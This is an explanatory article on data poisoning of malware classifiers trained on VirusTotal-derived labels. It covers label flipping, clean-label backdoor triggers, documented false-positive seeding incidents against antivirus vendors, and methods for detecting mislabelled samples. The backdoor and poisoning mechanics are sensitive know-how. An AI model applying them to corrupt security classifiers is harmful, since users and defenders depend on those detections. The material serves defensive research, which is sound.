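# Detecting data poisoning in training sets for malware classifiers

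## How malware classifiers get their training data, and how it can be poisoned

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a file is malicious or benign. Engineers give a learning algorithm a large collection of files, each labeled as malware or goodware (benign software), and the algorithm works out which properties go with which label, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Antivirus products traditionally compared each file with a database of signatures from known malware. That method catches only malware that somebody has already collected (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*). A classifier can sometimes also catch malware that nobody has seen before.

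Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. An attacker who adds files to the training set or changes its labels can change what the model learns, and the finished model may then let a piece of malware through or block an innocent program. Malware classifiers are exposed to this because much of their training data comes from strangers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that these classifiers need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Companies struggle to gather that many on their own, so they use feeds to which the public submits files.

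### From upload to label

Suppose there is a harmless free calendar program for Windows called calendar.exe, and someone uploads it to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can do this from a browser or with a script, and over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services then inspect the file. The uploader and the participating antivirus companies see the results, which the companies use to improve their own products. VirusTotal may also share the file itself with premium customers.

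Customers can license a live stream of every file VirusTotal analyses, with a new batch each minute, according to VirusTotal's *File intelligence feed*. Each entry has a download link and some scrambled, non-identifying data about the submitter, according to VirusTotal's technical notes. A company that finds something odd in the feed therefore cannot simply look up who sent it.

In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) counted about a million new files a day in VirusTotal's feed in late 2021. On first sight, 47% of these files triggered a detection from at least one antivirus (AV) engine, and 41% from at least four. Nobody can inspect that many files by hand, so people use the engines' verdicts to derive training labels, called AV labels.

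VirusTotal reports how many engines flag a file, such as 0 of 72 for calendar.exe, rather than labeling the file malicious or benign. Whoever builds the training set must turn that count into a label, usually by setting a threshold. Based on the 2021 figures, raising the threshold from one engine to four would change the label of about 6% of new files, or some 60,000 a day.

Much of the research on poisoning uses EMBER, a public dataset of Windows files. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) labelled a file malicious if more than 40 engines flagged it and benign if none did. Anderson and Roth acknowledged that this made the dataset relatively easy, since it leaves out the files on which engines disagree. The dataset's successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), lowers the threshold for malicious files to five engines and counts only engines with no known relationship, such as a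 shared licence or a common owner. A benign file must have no detections, even in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload. The new dataset discards the files in between.

The 30-day wait helps because some malware gets past every engine on its first day, and a dataset builder who labels it at once will call it benign. In a year of the feed, van Liebergen and colleagues found 600,000 files, about 0.3% of the new ones, that began with no detections and later had at least four. The median delay was 7 days and the mean about 24, so a month catches many of these files but not all. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, also reports files with zero detections that later turned out to have links to malicious behaviour. It therefore treats a clean scan as one sign of trust and looks for others to go with it.

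Researchers have never agreed on how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal. Fifty of them called a file malicious if a single engine did, and 104 used only one snapshot of the results. The team then had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for more than a year, starting in August 2018. The engines' verdicts changed frequently, and over half of the changes were reversed the next day. From day 50 to the end of the study, only about 9% of the files kept the same verdict from every engine.

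Counting votes smooths out most of this. Zhu and colleagues found that a file's overall label tended not to change when the threshold was between 2 and 39 engines. A stable label can still be wrong, though. In their tests on files of known origin, engines wrongly flagged harmless programs that had been run through an obfuscator, a tool that disguises code to protect it from copying. Groups of engines also tend to give the same verdicts, so five votes can be weaker evidence than five independent verdicts.

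Android researchers have had the same problem. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds shifted within four months, and *MH-1M* (2025) chose a threshold of four engines after trying several values. A file with exactly four detections is labeled malware under the *MH-1M* rule but excluded from the dataset under the EMBER2024 rule. An AV label therefore depends on the rule chosen and on engine verdicts that change over time, which matters when a later experiment treats the label as ground truth.

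### From file to numbers

A typical learning algorithm needs a file such as calendar.exe to be converted into a fixed list of numbers, called features. There are two broad ways to get these features. Static analysis examines the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and records what it does, such as the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system.

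EMBER is purely static. Windows programs share a common layout, the Portable Executable format, in which headers describe the file and sections hold its code and data. Anderson and Roth wrote software that reads this layout and produces 2,351 numbers per file. They come from eight groups:

- Five groups depend on the layout: general facts such as file size, header fields such as the timestamp and linker version, the functions the program imports from Windows libraries, the functions it exports, and the size and randomness of each section.
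- Three groups ignore the layout: how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, how byte values go together with local randomness, and statistics about readable text, including how many web addresses it contains.

Imports take up 1,280 of the 2,351 places. There are too many library and function names to give each its own place, so the software uses a hash function to assign each library name to one of 256 places and each function name to one of 1,024. Unrelated names can share a place. Later versions of the feature list are longer. Version 2 has 2,381 numbers, and the version that came with EMBER2024 has 2,568, adding details of the file's digital signature, among other things.

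Most large classifiers rely on static features mainly because these are fast to check. Severi and colleagues note that products on users' machines run under strict time limits, and a static check can finish before the program starts. Static features are also far easier to collect for millions of training files than sandbox recordings. But they describe what a file looks like, which its creator can change without changing what it does. Anderson and Roth mention that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can get every case right.

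The baseline model is a large set of small decision trees that the program LightGBM fits one after another. It detected more than 98.2% of the malware in the test set while wrongly flagging under 1% of the harmless files. Training took three hours on a 2015 laptop.

### Why the training never ends

Software changes over time, and a classifier that isn't trained on newer samples gets worse. Researchers call this concept drift. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes drift between classes, roughly the arrival of new malware families, from drift within a class, roughly changes in existing families. It also cites an industry figure of more than 300,000 malicious Windows files detected per day.

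How fast a model decays depends on how the files it classifies change. Joyce and colleagues trained a model on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks, where it still performed well. On malware families absent from the training data, its score for ranking malware above goodware (1 is perfect) fell from about 0.997 to 0.899. Some of that drop comes from the imbalance in the second test, which had only 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 benign ones, but new families do seem harder for the model to detect.

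Retraining on new files keeps a malware classifier up to date. *Trident* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which experts periodically label a selection of new samples, as effective but costly and slow. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies: never retrain, retrain on a schedule, or retrain only when a detector signals drift. Because retraining requires new data, a company cannot protect itself from poisoning by building one clean dataset and keeping it forever. Each retraining brings in more outside files, and calendar.exe enters the training set with them, as a row of 2,351 numbers and a label of 0 for benign.

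### The kinds of poisoning

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) divides poisoning techniques into those that inject crafted samples and those that manipulate labels.

Label flipping means giving a training sample the wrong label. For example, calendar.exe might be labeled 1, for malware, although it is harmless. One wrong label among hundreds of thousands will probably have little effect, but several hundred on similar programs could train the model to classify calendar programs as malware. Label flipping also includes labeling malware as benign.

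Feature injection changes the file but not its label. The attacker adds a property that makes no difference to the user, such as an unusual version number, to calendar.exe and many other harmless programs, then uploads them all. The training set then contains a few thousand files with this version number, all benign, so the learning algorithm wrongly learns to treat the number as a sign that a file is benign.

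That example is also a clean-label attack, because every poisoned sample carries its true label. The altered calendar is still harmless, and the engines correctly classify it as benign. A defender who rechecks every label in the training set will find no errors.

The peculiar version number is the trigger, the injected pattern that the poisoned model has learned to associate with goodware. The backdoor is the resulting behaviour. When the attacker later releases ransomware with the same version number, the model classifies it as benign, but it still detects the identical ransomware without the number. Severi and colleagues formalise this with a model F trained on clean data and a poisoned model G, each giving 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. The attacker wants G(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x, but F(t) = 1 and G(t) = 0 for a malicious file t that carries the trigger.

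The categories can overlap. An attacker who can set labels could put a trigger into malware and label it benign, combining feature injection with label flipping.

### What the attacker is after

Some attackers may try to make the classifier useless by increasing both missed malware and false alarms, which Kozák and Jureček call an availability attack. They tested poisoning with altered goodware and with altered malware, and found that the goodware did more damage. Customers who see their ordinary programs blocked also lose faith in the product, which may be the attacker's goal. But this attack is hard to hide, because the company will see accuracy fall as soon as it tests the new model on files it trusts.

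An attacker may have the narrower aim of getting one chosen file misclassified, so that a rival's calendar program is blocked or a particular piece of malware is let through. The attacker does not need to change that file, because the poisoning changes how the model classifies it and files similar to it. The model's overall accuracy can barely change.

With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to decide in advance which malware to protect, because the classifier should label any future file that carries the trigger as benign. But the attacker has to build the trigger into each of those files without breaking them, and a defender who discovers the pattern can search all files for it. Like an attack on one file, a backdoor hardly affects the results of ordinary accuracy tests.

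*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, according to the OECD's summary. Letting chosen malware through and planting a backdoor are both integrity attacks under this scheme, but it is useful to separate them here because they leave different traces in the training files.

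### Who controls what

An outsider who uploads calendar.exe has full control over its contents and chooses when to upload it and how many variants to send. Other people control the later steps. Antivirus companies decide what their engines flag. Whoever builds the dataset sets the threshold and the waiting time, and decides which files to keep. The company that trains the model picks the features and the algorithm, and can add its own vetted files.

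An outsider can normally choose a file's content but not its label. Severi and colleagues base their whole attack on this assumption, arguing that it would be extremely hard to steer a committee of dozens of automated engines. They therefore treat the clean-label route as close to a necessity for an outsider. Label spoofing has since weakened the assumption. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this technique, which alters a file so that the engines themselves give it the wrong label. The assumption also doesn't apply to insiders or anyone else who can edit the stored labels directly.

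An outsider does not control which uploads are selected either. Joyce and colleagues drew 50,500 files at random from each week's uploads, which would be less than 1% of arrivals at the 2021 rate. They also skipped any file that closely resembled one they had already picked that week. They did this to get a varied dataset, but it would also exclude most of a large batch of nearly identical poisoned calendars. A company that trains on most of the feed without such a filter would take in far more of them.

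### Counting poisons, and the cost of finding them

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. It means little unless one knows whether it counts the poisoned samples for one target or for all of them. Suppose an attacker wants 20 files misclassified and plants 30 poisoned samples for each in a training set of 600,000. The rate is 0.005% per target and 0.1% overall.

The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test files that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. If 200 pieces of malware carry the trigger and the model labels 150 of them benign, the rate is 75%. A fair count includes only files that an unpoisoned model would have detected, since every classifier misses some malware even when it has not been poisoned.

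Recall is the share of poisoned samples that a detector finds, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. When poisoned samples are rare, a detector with high recall usually has low precision.

EMBER's labelled training set has 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious files. Suppose 6,000 of the benign-labelled files are poisoned, which is 1% of the whole set and 2% of the benign half. Suppose also that a filter run over the benign half catches 90% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags only 5% of the clean ones.

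| | Files | Removed | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Good | 294,000 | 14,700 | 279,300 |
| Total | 300,000 | 20,100 | 279,900 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 5,400 out of 20,100, or about 27%, so nearly three of every four files the filter removes are good. In general, if p is the share of poisons, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms among good files, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is small, precision is high only if f is very small. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to about 79%. If the attacker uses only 600 poisons, the original filter's precision drops to about 3.5%.

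Whether this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged files. Deleting them removes 5% of the good benign files, and a filter for oddities will tend to delete unusual goodware, which the model needs to avoid false alarms later. Having analysts check the files saves the goodware, but at ten minutes each, the 20,100 files would take 3,350 hours. Either way, the 600 poisons that the filter misses stay in the training set, and whether they are enough for the attack to succeed depends on the attack.

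Even without an attack, the same filter would wrongly flag 15,000 files in a clean set of 300,000 benign files. With 6,000 poisons present, it flags 20,100. A defender who has never seen a clean version of the data has little to compare that number with.

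## Two reported cases of tampering with shared malware samples

Much of the evidence on poisoning malware classifiers comes from experiments, but two reports describe people tampering with the samples that antivirus companies share. In one, somebody uploaded a wave of altered ransomware to VirusTotal around 2020. In the other, somebody spent years sending antivirus companies doctored copies of ordinary programs, and two anonymous sources told Reuters in August 2015 that the culprit was Kaspersky Lab, a Russian competitor. Neither report includes a before-and-after test of a trained classifier, so they are better evidence of how labels go wrong than of how wrong labels affect a model.

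### Ransomware that mostly would not run

The 2020 case appears as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that typically locks a victim's files for ransom. They found that many of its samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time.

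The samples contained equivalent readable text, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They also shared a compile time, the timestamp that a compiler writes into a program when building it. Criminals who release new versions of their ransomware normally build each one separately, so the timestamps should differ. Varying code with a single timestamp suggests that someone took one finished program and changed its instructions afterwards. McAfee's researchers concluded this, and they identified the tool used, a freely available program that rewrites code so that each copy looks different.

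All of these clues are static. EMBER's features include the timestamp and statistics about readable text, so if the mutants had entered a training set, they would have had matching or very similar values for those features. A defender could look for such a batch by grouping recent uploads by timestamp, although timestamps are easy to forge.

Running the files would have added another clue. MITRE writes in its summary that the variants "would not always be executable", and in its list of the attack's steps that most of them failed to run. Several vendors still classified them as members of the ransomware family. It is hard to call that label simply right or wrong, because the files derive from real ransomware and resemble it, but the ones that don't run can't lock anyone's files.

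MITRE also writes that the mutants poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise this family. An earlier version of the text, in a copy of the project's files on Hack Liberty, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee, describes the models themselves as poisoned, and lists its source as "None". Neither version names the ransomware, gives the number of samples or identifies a model that got worse. Some of the mutants may well have ended up in training sets, since antivirus companies draw on VirusTotal's feed. But a few more copies of ransomware labelled as malware might not harm a classifier.

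Nobody has established the motive either. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt training data, but a criminal checking which mutants escaped detection, or a student trying out a new tool, would have produced much the same wave. MITRE's July 2026 release still lists the actor as unknown and cites no references. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also lists the case but repeats MITRE's wording, so there is still only one report from one team.

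### Harmless files with false verdicts

The Kaspersky Lab story begins with a complaint about copying. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on the company's research blog, Securelist, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged the file.

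Kaspersky Lab repeated the test on a larger scale and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten falsely detected files, and as many as 14 companies flagged a single file.

The antivirus company ESET thought this looked worse than it was. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, points out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files. One company flagged all of them, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky Lab conceded that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb that flag anything unusual. Heuristics should have flagged the ten files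 without a false detection about as often as the others, so comparing the two groups could have shown how many detections were copied, but Kaspersky Lab's post gives no result for those ten files.

Some copying almost certainly took place, though. Kaspersky Lab admitted that it and other antivirus companies had been scanning suspicious files with each other's products for years. Staff from Kaspersky Lab and ESET then accepted in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that a false alarm can pass from one vendor to the next. They added that the company then running VirusTotal had never endorsed using the service to validate samples. Panda Security, another rival, called the problem industry-wide in *Automated false positives* and said no vendor was immune.

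The effect of copied verdicts on a training set depends on the labeling rule. A harmless file with 14 detections would count as malware under a threshold of four or five engines, but not under the original EMBER rule, which requires more than 40. The newer EMBER2024 rule, which counts only engines with no known relationship, would not necessarily help, because a company can copy a rival's verdict without having a licence from it or sharing an owner.

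ESET's post also mentions a report by the journalist Larry Seltzer that at least two antivirus programs later flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET wondered whether the false detections had led to a rule against that compiler's output. If so, ten wrong labels led to a wrong rule about a much larger group of programs, which is also how label flipping could damage a classifier.

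The two companies disagreed about the remedy. Kaspersky Lab blamed product tests that scan hundreds of thousands of unchecked files, because a product looks bad in such tests if it fails to flag what its rivals flag. It wanted testers to run a smaller number of validated samples instead. ESET replied that the problem was the lack of validation, and that a good static test was better than a bad dynamic one. Training data also needs validation, because a sandbox recording of a harmless file is of little use if its label comes from a copied verdict.

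A third antivirus company, Dr.Web, ran a test without planting any false verdicts. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing lab and had openly said they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web never did. Copying could explain the increase, but so could similar heuristics in several products, and Sharov described only two files.

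### Doctored copies of ordinary programs

Suppose someone adds malicious code to a copy of calendar.exe, a harmless calendar program, and uploads the copy. Engines that flag the copy are right to do so. But it is otherwise almost identical to the original, so an automated system that looks for files resembling known malware may start to block the original as well.

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, by Jia and Batchelder, describes an attack on Microsoft. On 6 March 2013, somebody poisoned the company's automated systems with hundreds of crafted files. The next day, Microsoft wrongly detected a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

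Dennis Batchelder, then Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that the printer code closely resembled a file that Microsoft had already ruled malicious. Someone had taken a legitimate file and put bad code into it. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found hundreds and eventually thousands of good files altered to look bad. In October 2013, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia) reported thousands of crafted files and suspect telemetry every month, and warned that the attackers were exploiting the way companies share samples.

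Kaspersky Lab reported the same problem. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that in November 2012 its products had wrongly flagged the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the QQ messaging client. For several months before that, the company had received several dozen slightly modified versions of these programs, with malicious code added, through VirusTotal and similar channels. Its systems stored them as malware. The false alarms began when the real developers released updates that looked very similar to the stored files.

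Two other companies described similar files to Reuters. Avast's staff found doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer said waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for some four years, the last in early 2013, and stopped after the company set up filters and improved its detection engine.

Four competing companies each said they had received crafted files, and Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab traced specific false alarms to those files. This is good evidence that somebody was attacking antivirus automation. None of the companies identified the sender, who is difficult to trace when files are uploaded through a shared service such as VirusTotal.

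In the 2010 test, antivirus engines seem to have copied one another's verdict on a file. These attacks needed no such copying, because a single company's system extended its verdict on a doctored file to a clean one. The two effects could also combine, since other companies may copy a large company's false alarm. The former Kaspersky Lab employees told Reuters that many smaller security companies followed Microsoft's lead.

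A dataset builder who collected the Brother installer on the wrong day could have added it to a training set with a malware vote that an outsider had caused. Enough such votes would amount to label flipping, although *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) still assumes that attackers have no control over labels. The Microsoft incident shows that outsiders could influence at least one engine's verdicts, but not that they could choose the final label in a dataset that combines verdicts from dozens of engines.

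The attacks also caused only one kind of labeling error, making harmless programs look malicious. None of these companies described the opposite error, which an attacker would need to pass malware off as goodware, or any damage to a trained classifier. Kaspersky Lab's system, by its founder's account, compared incoming files with a database of known malware. In label spoofing, the altered file itself gets the wrong label, whereas in these attacks the altered file got a defensible label and its clean original was wrongly flagged.

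### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees that the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging good files as malicious. They said it had done this for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013, and that its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he believed were copying his software, and that company researchers had spent weeks or months at a time studying competitors' products to find out how to fool them.

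Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with 20 harmless files, which it later made public, and said that it had itself been a victim in 2012. It also said that leading antivirus vendors had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and that it was still unclear who was behind them. According to Eugene Kaspersky, people at the meeting had considered whether the culprit was another antivirus vendor or a powerful attacker adjusting malware to avoid detection. Two weeks after the first story, Reuters followed up with emails from anonymous sources. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be legitimate and repeated its denial.

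Little public evidence has ever supported the accusation. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, so outsiders had little to check. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Batchelder would not comment on whether the company had played any role. AVG's four years of bad samples match the period the former employees described, but another culprit active in those years could also have sent them. Avast's chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers having fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, who ran Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was not clear that Kaspersky Lab would have deliberately attacked another company, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims.

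The openly described test can be confused with the alleged campaign because both involve VirusTotal and false alarms. In the test, Kaspersky Lab put false verdicts on useless files that nobody had installed, whereas the alleged campaign used malicious code to make rivals' products treat programs that people relied on as malware. The company's admission that it ran the test is not evidence that it ran the campaign, but it does show that the company knew how readily verdicts could spread.

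### Copying in 2025

Reuters reported in 2015 that security companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without question. That improvement may not have lasted. In *Details of False Alarms* (2025), the independent testing lab AV-Comparatives lists the excuses vendors make when it catches them flagging clean files. One is that the file must be malware because other vendors detect it on a multi-scanning service, which the lab calls "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe". This is evidence that vendors copy each other's detections, but it doesn't show an attack.

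The lab's results for September 2025 also show how a single error can turn into several votes. Bitdefender, Total Defense, G Data and VIPRE flagged the same seven harmless software packages under the same detection names, which suggests that they share an engine. ESET, Quick Heal, Microsoft and McAfee also flagged one of these packages, Apmadmin, making eight products in all. Even if the four that seem to share an engine count as one, that leaves five, enough for a malware label under the EMBER2024 rule if all of them had flagged the same file on VirusTotal. They may have flagged different files within the package, and the lab tested installed products rather than VirusTotal's scanners. Still, five detections on a harmless program give a defender no particular reason to suspect an attacker.

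## Flipped labels, and how mislabelled samples are found

Neither reported incident included a test of a trained classifier, so evidence of how wrong labels affect a model has to come from experiments. In the simplest experiments, a researcher flips the labels of randomly chosen training files, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs.

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested the effect of flipped labels on eight types of model. They used 216,352 Windows files, 140,849 of them malware, with 54 static features each. They trained on 85% of the files and tested on the rest, first with clean labels, then with 10% of the training labels in each class flipped, then with 20%.

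| Model | Test accuracy, clean labels (%) | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Change at 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 97.4 | 86.6 | 82.2 | −15.3 |
| Logistic regression | 92.3 | 83.3 | 77.6 | −14.8 |
| Support vector machine | 92.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | −16.6 |
| Random forest | 83.7 | 80.1 | 72.8 | −10.9 |
| Perceptron | 75.4 | 40.2 | 49.4 | −26.0 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 73.0 | 72.4 | 62.7 | −10.3 |
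| Multi-layer perceptron | 71.9 | 83.3 | 76.9 | +4.9 |
| Decision tree | 59.7 | 51.9 | 40.3 | −19.4 |

Seven of the eight models lost between 10 and 26 percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped, but several were poor to begin with. About 65% of the files are malware, so a program that labelled everything malicious would have scored about 65%. The decision tree did worse than that on clean data, despite classifying 99.96% of its training files correctly. Aryal and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting, since they did little tuning. The multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, improved by 11 points when 10% of its labels were flipped, and two other models did better with 20% flipped than with 10%. These gains probably reflect unstable training more than poisoning.

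Logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours worked well on clean data, and both lost about 15 points. Even these losses look rather large, because random flips in both directions tend to cancel out. The results at 10% are also close to the 83.9% and 87.9% that the two models would score if they were trained on clean data and tested with a tenth of the test labels flipped. Aryal and colleagues state that they poisoned only the training data, so this may be a coincidence, but somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

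They also acknowledge that they tried only one generic attack on one dataset. The attack would be clumsy, because flipping 10% of this training set means changing about 18,000 labels, and the fall in accuracy would reveal it.

### Wrong labels on similar files

A much smaller number of wrong labels can do more harm if they all push the model in the same direction. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) started from real Windows malware that automated tools had altered to look benign to a classifier while keeping its function. They added some of this altered malware, often labelled benign, to the training data for new classifiers that used EMBER's static features. They trained 99 classifiers on each of two datasets, varying the overall poisoning rate from 0.1% to 20% and the share of added files with the wrong label from none to all.

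In the dataset sorted by malware family, a classifier trained without poisoned files missed 26.1% of the altered malware in the test set. When altered malware labelled benign made up 0.5% of the training data, the classifier missed 92.8%. Excluding the files that the first classifier missed, the attack success rate was still at least 90%.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.996 before and after the poisoning. Even with 20% of the training data poisoned, it fell only to 0.991.

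These wrong labels all marked malware as goodware, and they were all on files that a handful of tools had altered. The classifier therefore learned to treat such files as goodware, whereas random flips have no consistent pattern for it to learn. When at most 10% of the added files were mislabelled, the classifier generally got better at catching altered malware, because the correctly labelled files gave it examples to learn from. When 20% or more were mislabelled, it got worse, regardless of the poisoning rate.

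The increase from 26% to 93% may not occur with a large commercial training set. The family dataset contains few families and many similar files, and a classifier trained on it found only 28% of the malware in the other dataset, which is sorted by malware type and more varied. On the more varied dataset, the clean classifier already missed 72.9% of the altered malware, so poisoning could not raise the miss rate as much, but it still raised it when most of the added files were mislabelled.

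Košťál and Jureček assigned the wrong labels themselves. A real attacker would have to edit the stored labels or use label spoofing, which *Trust Under Siege* (2025) studies on Android.

### Nearest neighbours

A defender can look for wrong labels by checking each label against the rest of the training set. The three common methods need no clean reference data, but they all depend on most labels being right.

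The nearest-neighbour check relies on similar files usually having the same label. Each file is already a row of numbers, so a program can rescale the columns, to stop large numbers such as file size from dominating, and then measure the distance between any two rows. For each file it finds the k closest others and computes

d = (number of neighbours with a different label) / k.

Suppose setup.exe is labelled benign and k is 10. Nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled malicious and one is labelled benign, so the score d is 9/10 = 0.9. A program that flags any file with a score above 0.5 would flag setup.exe. Some of the neighbours' labels may also be wrong, but four of the nine malicious labels would have to be wrong for the corrected score to fall to 0.5.

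The score doesn't show why the label is out of place. Setup.exe may be malware that the antivirus engines missed, or a harmless installer built with the same packing tool as nine pieces of malware.

This check can miss wrong labels that come in groups. If an attacker gets benign labels onto eleven nearly identical pieces of malware, the ten nearest neighbours of each one are the other ten, which have the same label, so d = 0. Raising k to 50 adds forty neighbours, and if these are correctly labelled as malware, d rises to 0.8. But eleven versions of an unusual harmless tool would also score 0.8 if the other files around them were malware. A large k therefore catches bigger groups of wrong labels but also flags rare goodware.

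### Training loss

During training, a model gives each file a probability of being malicious. The loss measures how badly that probability fits the file's label. A common version is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the file's label. If setup.exe is labelled benign and the model gives it a 2% chance of being benign, the loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. A file whose label gets a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05.

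Models with enough capacity eventually memorise wrong labels as well, and then the loss stops being informative. But a model usually learns a correct label sooner, because many other files support it. So the defender records the loss throughout training and looks for files on which it stays high. The loss jumps about from step to step, which is why Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, keep a running average:

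new average = γ × current loss + (1 − γ) × old average,

where γ is between 0 and 1. They then set aside the files with the highest averages.

In *Differential Training*, Xu, Li and Deng (2021) got a clearer signal by training two neural networks of the same design, one on the whole dataset and the other on a small random subset. A correctly labelled app tends to behave similarly in both. In a demonstration on 50,000 Android apps with 10% of the labels flipped, the distance between the loss patterns of correctly and incorrectly labelled apps was 0.003 for the network trained on everything, 0.010 for the one trained on 3,000 apps, and 0.044 for the two combined. Their full method repeats this over several rounds, each time flipping the labels of apps whose losses stand out.

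A file can also have high loss because its malware family is rare. In one Android dataset that Zhang and colleagues describe, the largest family has 1,530 samples, while a small one has 14. With only 14 samples, a model learns the small family slowly, so its correct labels look like errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a suspicious file but discard its label, and use the model to predict a new one. They give that prediction very little weight if the file seems to belong to a rare family.

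### Confident learning

Confident learning avoids memorised labels by using out-of-sample predictions, which means each file's label is predicted by a model that wasn't trained on that file. The defender splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth, then repeats this until every file has a prediction.

Next, the defender sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for malware is the average probability of being malicious that the model gives to files labelled malicious. If the threshold is 0.85 and setup.exe, labelled benign, gets a probability of 0.93, it counts as probable malware with the wrong label. At 0.70 it wouldn't, even though most classifiers would label it malware. Setting thresholds this way accounts for a model being generally more confident about one class than the other.

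The counts go into a small table. An illustration by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MalWhiteout*, has 200 files:

| | Probably malware | Probably goodware |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled malicious | 90 | 10 |
| Labelled benign | 20 | 80 |

Dividing by 200 gives an estimate that 10% of the dataset is malware labelled benign and 5% is goodware labelled malicious. The defender then uses these estimates to decide how many of the most suspicious files in each group to remove or relabel.

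Groups of similar samples with the same wrong label are hard to detect here too. If 500 similar malware samples are labelled benign and spread evenly over the five parts, each model trains on 400 of them and may well agree with the wrong label on the other 100.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such methods on image and tabular data, but not on malware. No method was best in every case. Out-of-sample predictions did not consistently help, and most methods other than confident learning worked better with predictions from ordinary training. The most reliable approach averaged the predicted probabilities over the whole training run, then compared the probability of the assigned label with that of the most likely alternative. However, the benchmark let each method flag exactly as many samples as there were errors, and that number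 is unknown for a new batch of malware labels.

### How well the checks work on malware

Xu and colleagues tested their two-network method on three Android datasets of 69,000 to 129,000 apps. It cut the number of wrong labels to 12.6%, 17.4% and 35.3% of the original. They also measured how much the cleaning improved three existing malware classifiers when about 10% of the labels were wrong. Drebin's F1 score fell from 93.3% with correct labels to 73.2% with the wrong ones, and cleaning raised it to 84.4%. DeepRefiner lost only about two points to the wrong labels, so cleaning could recover little.

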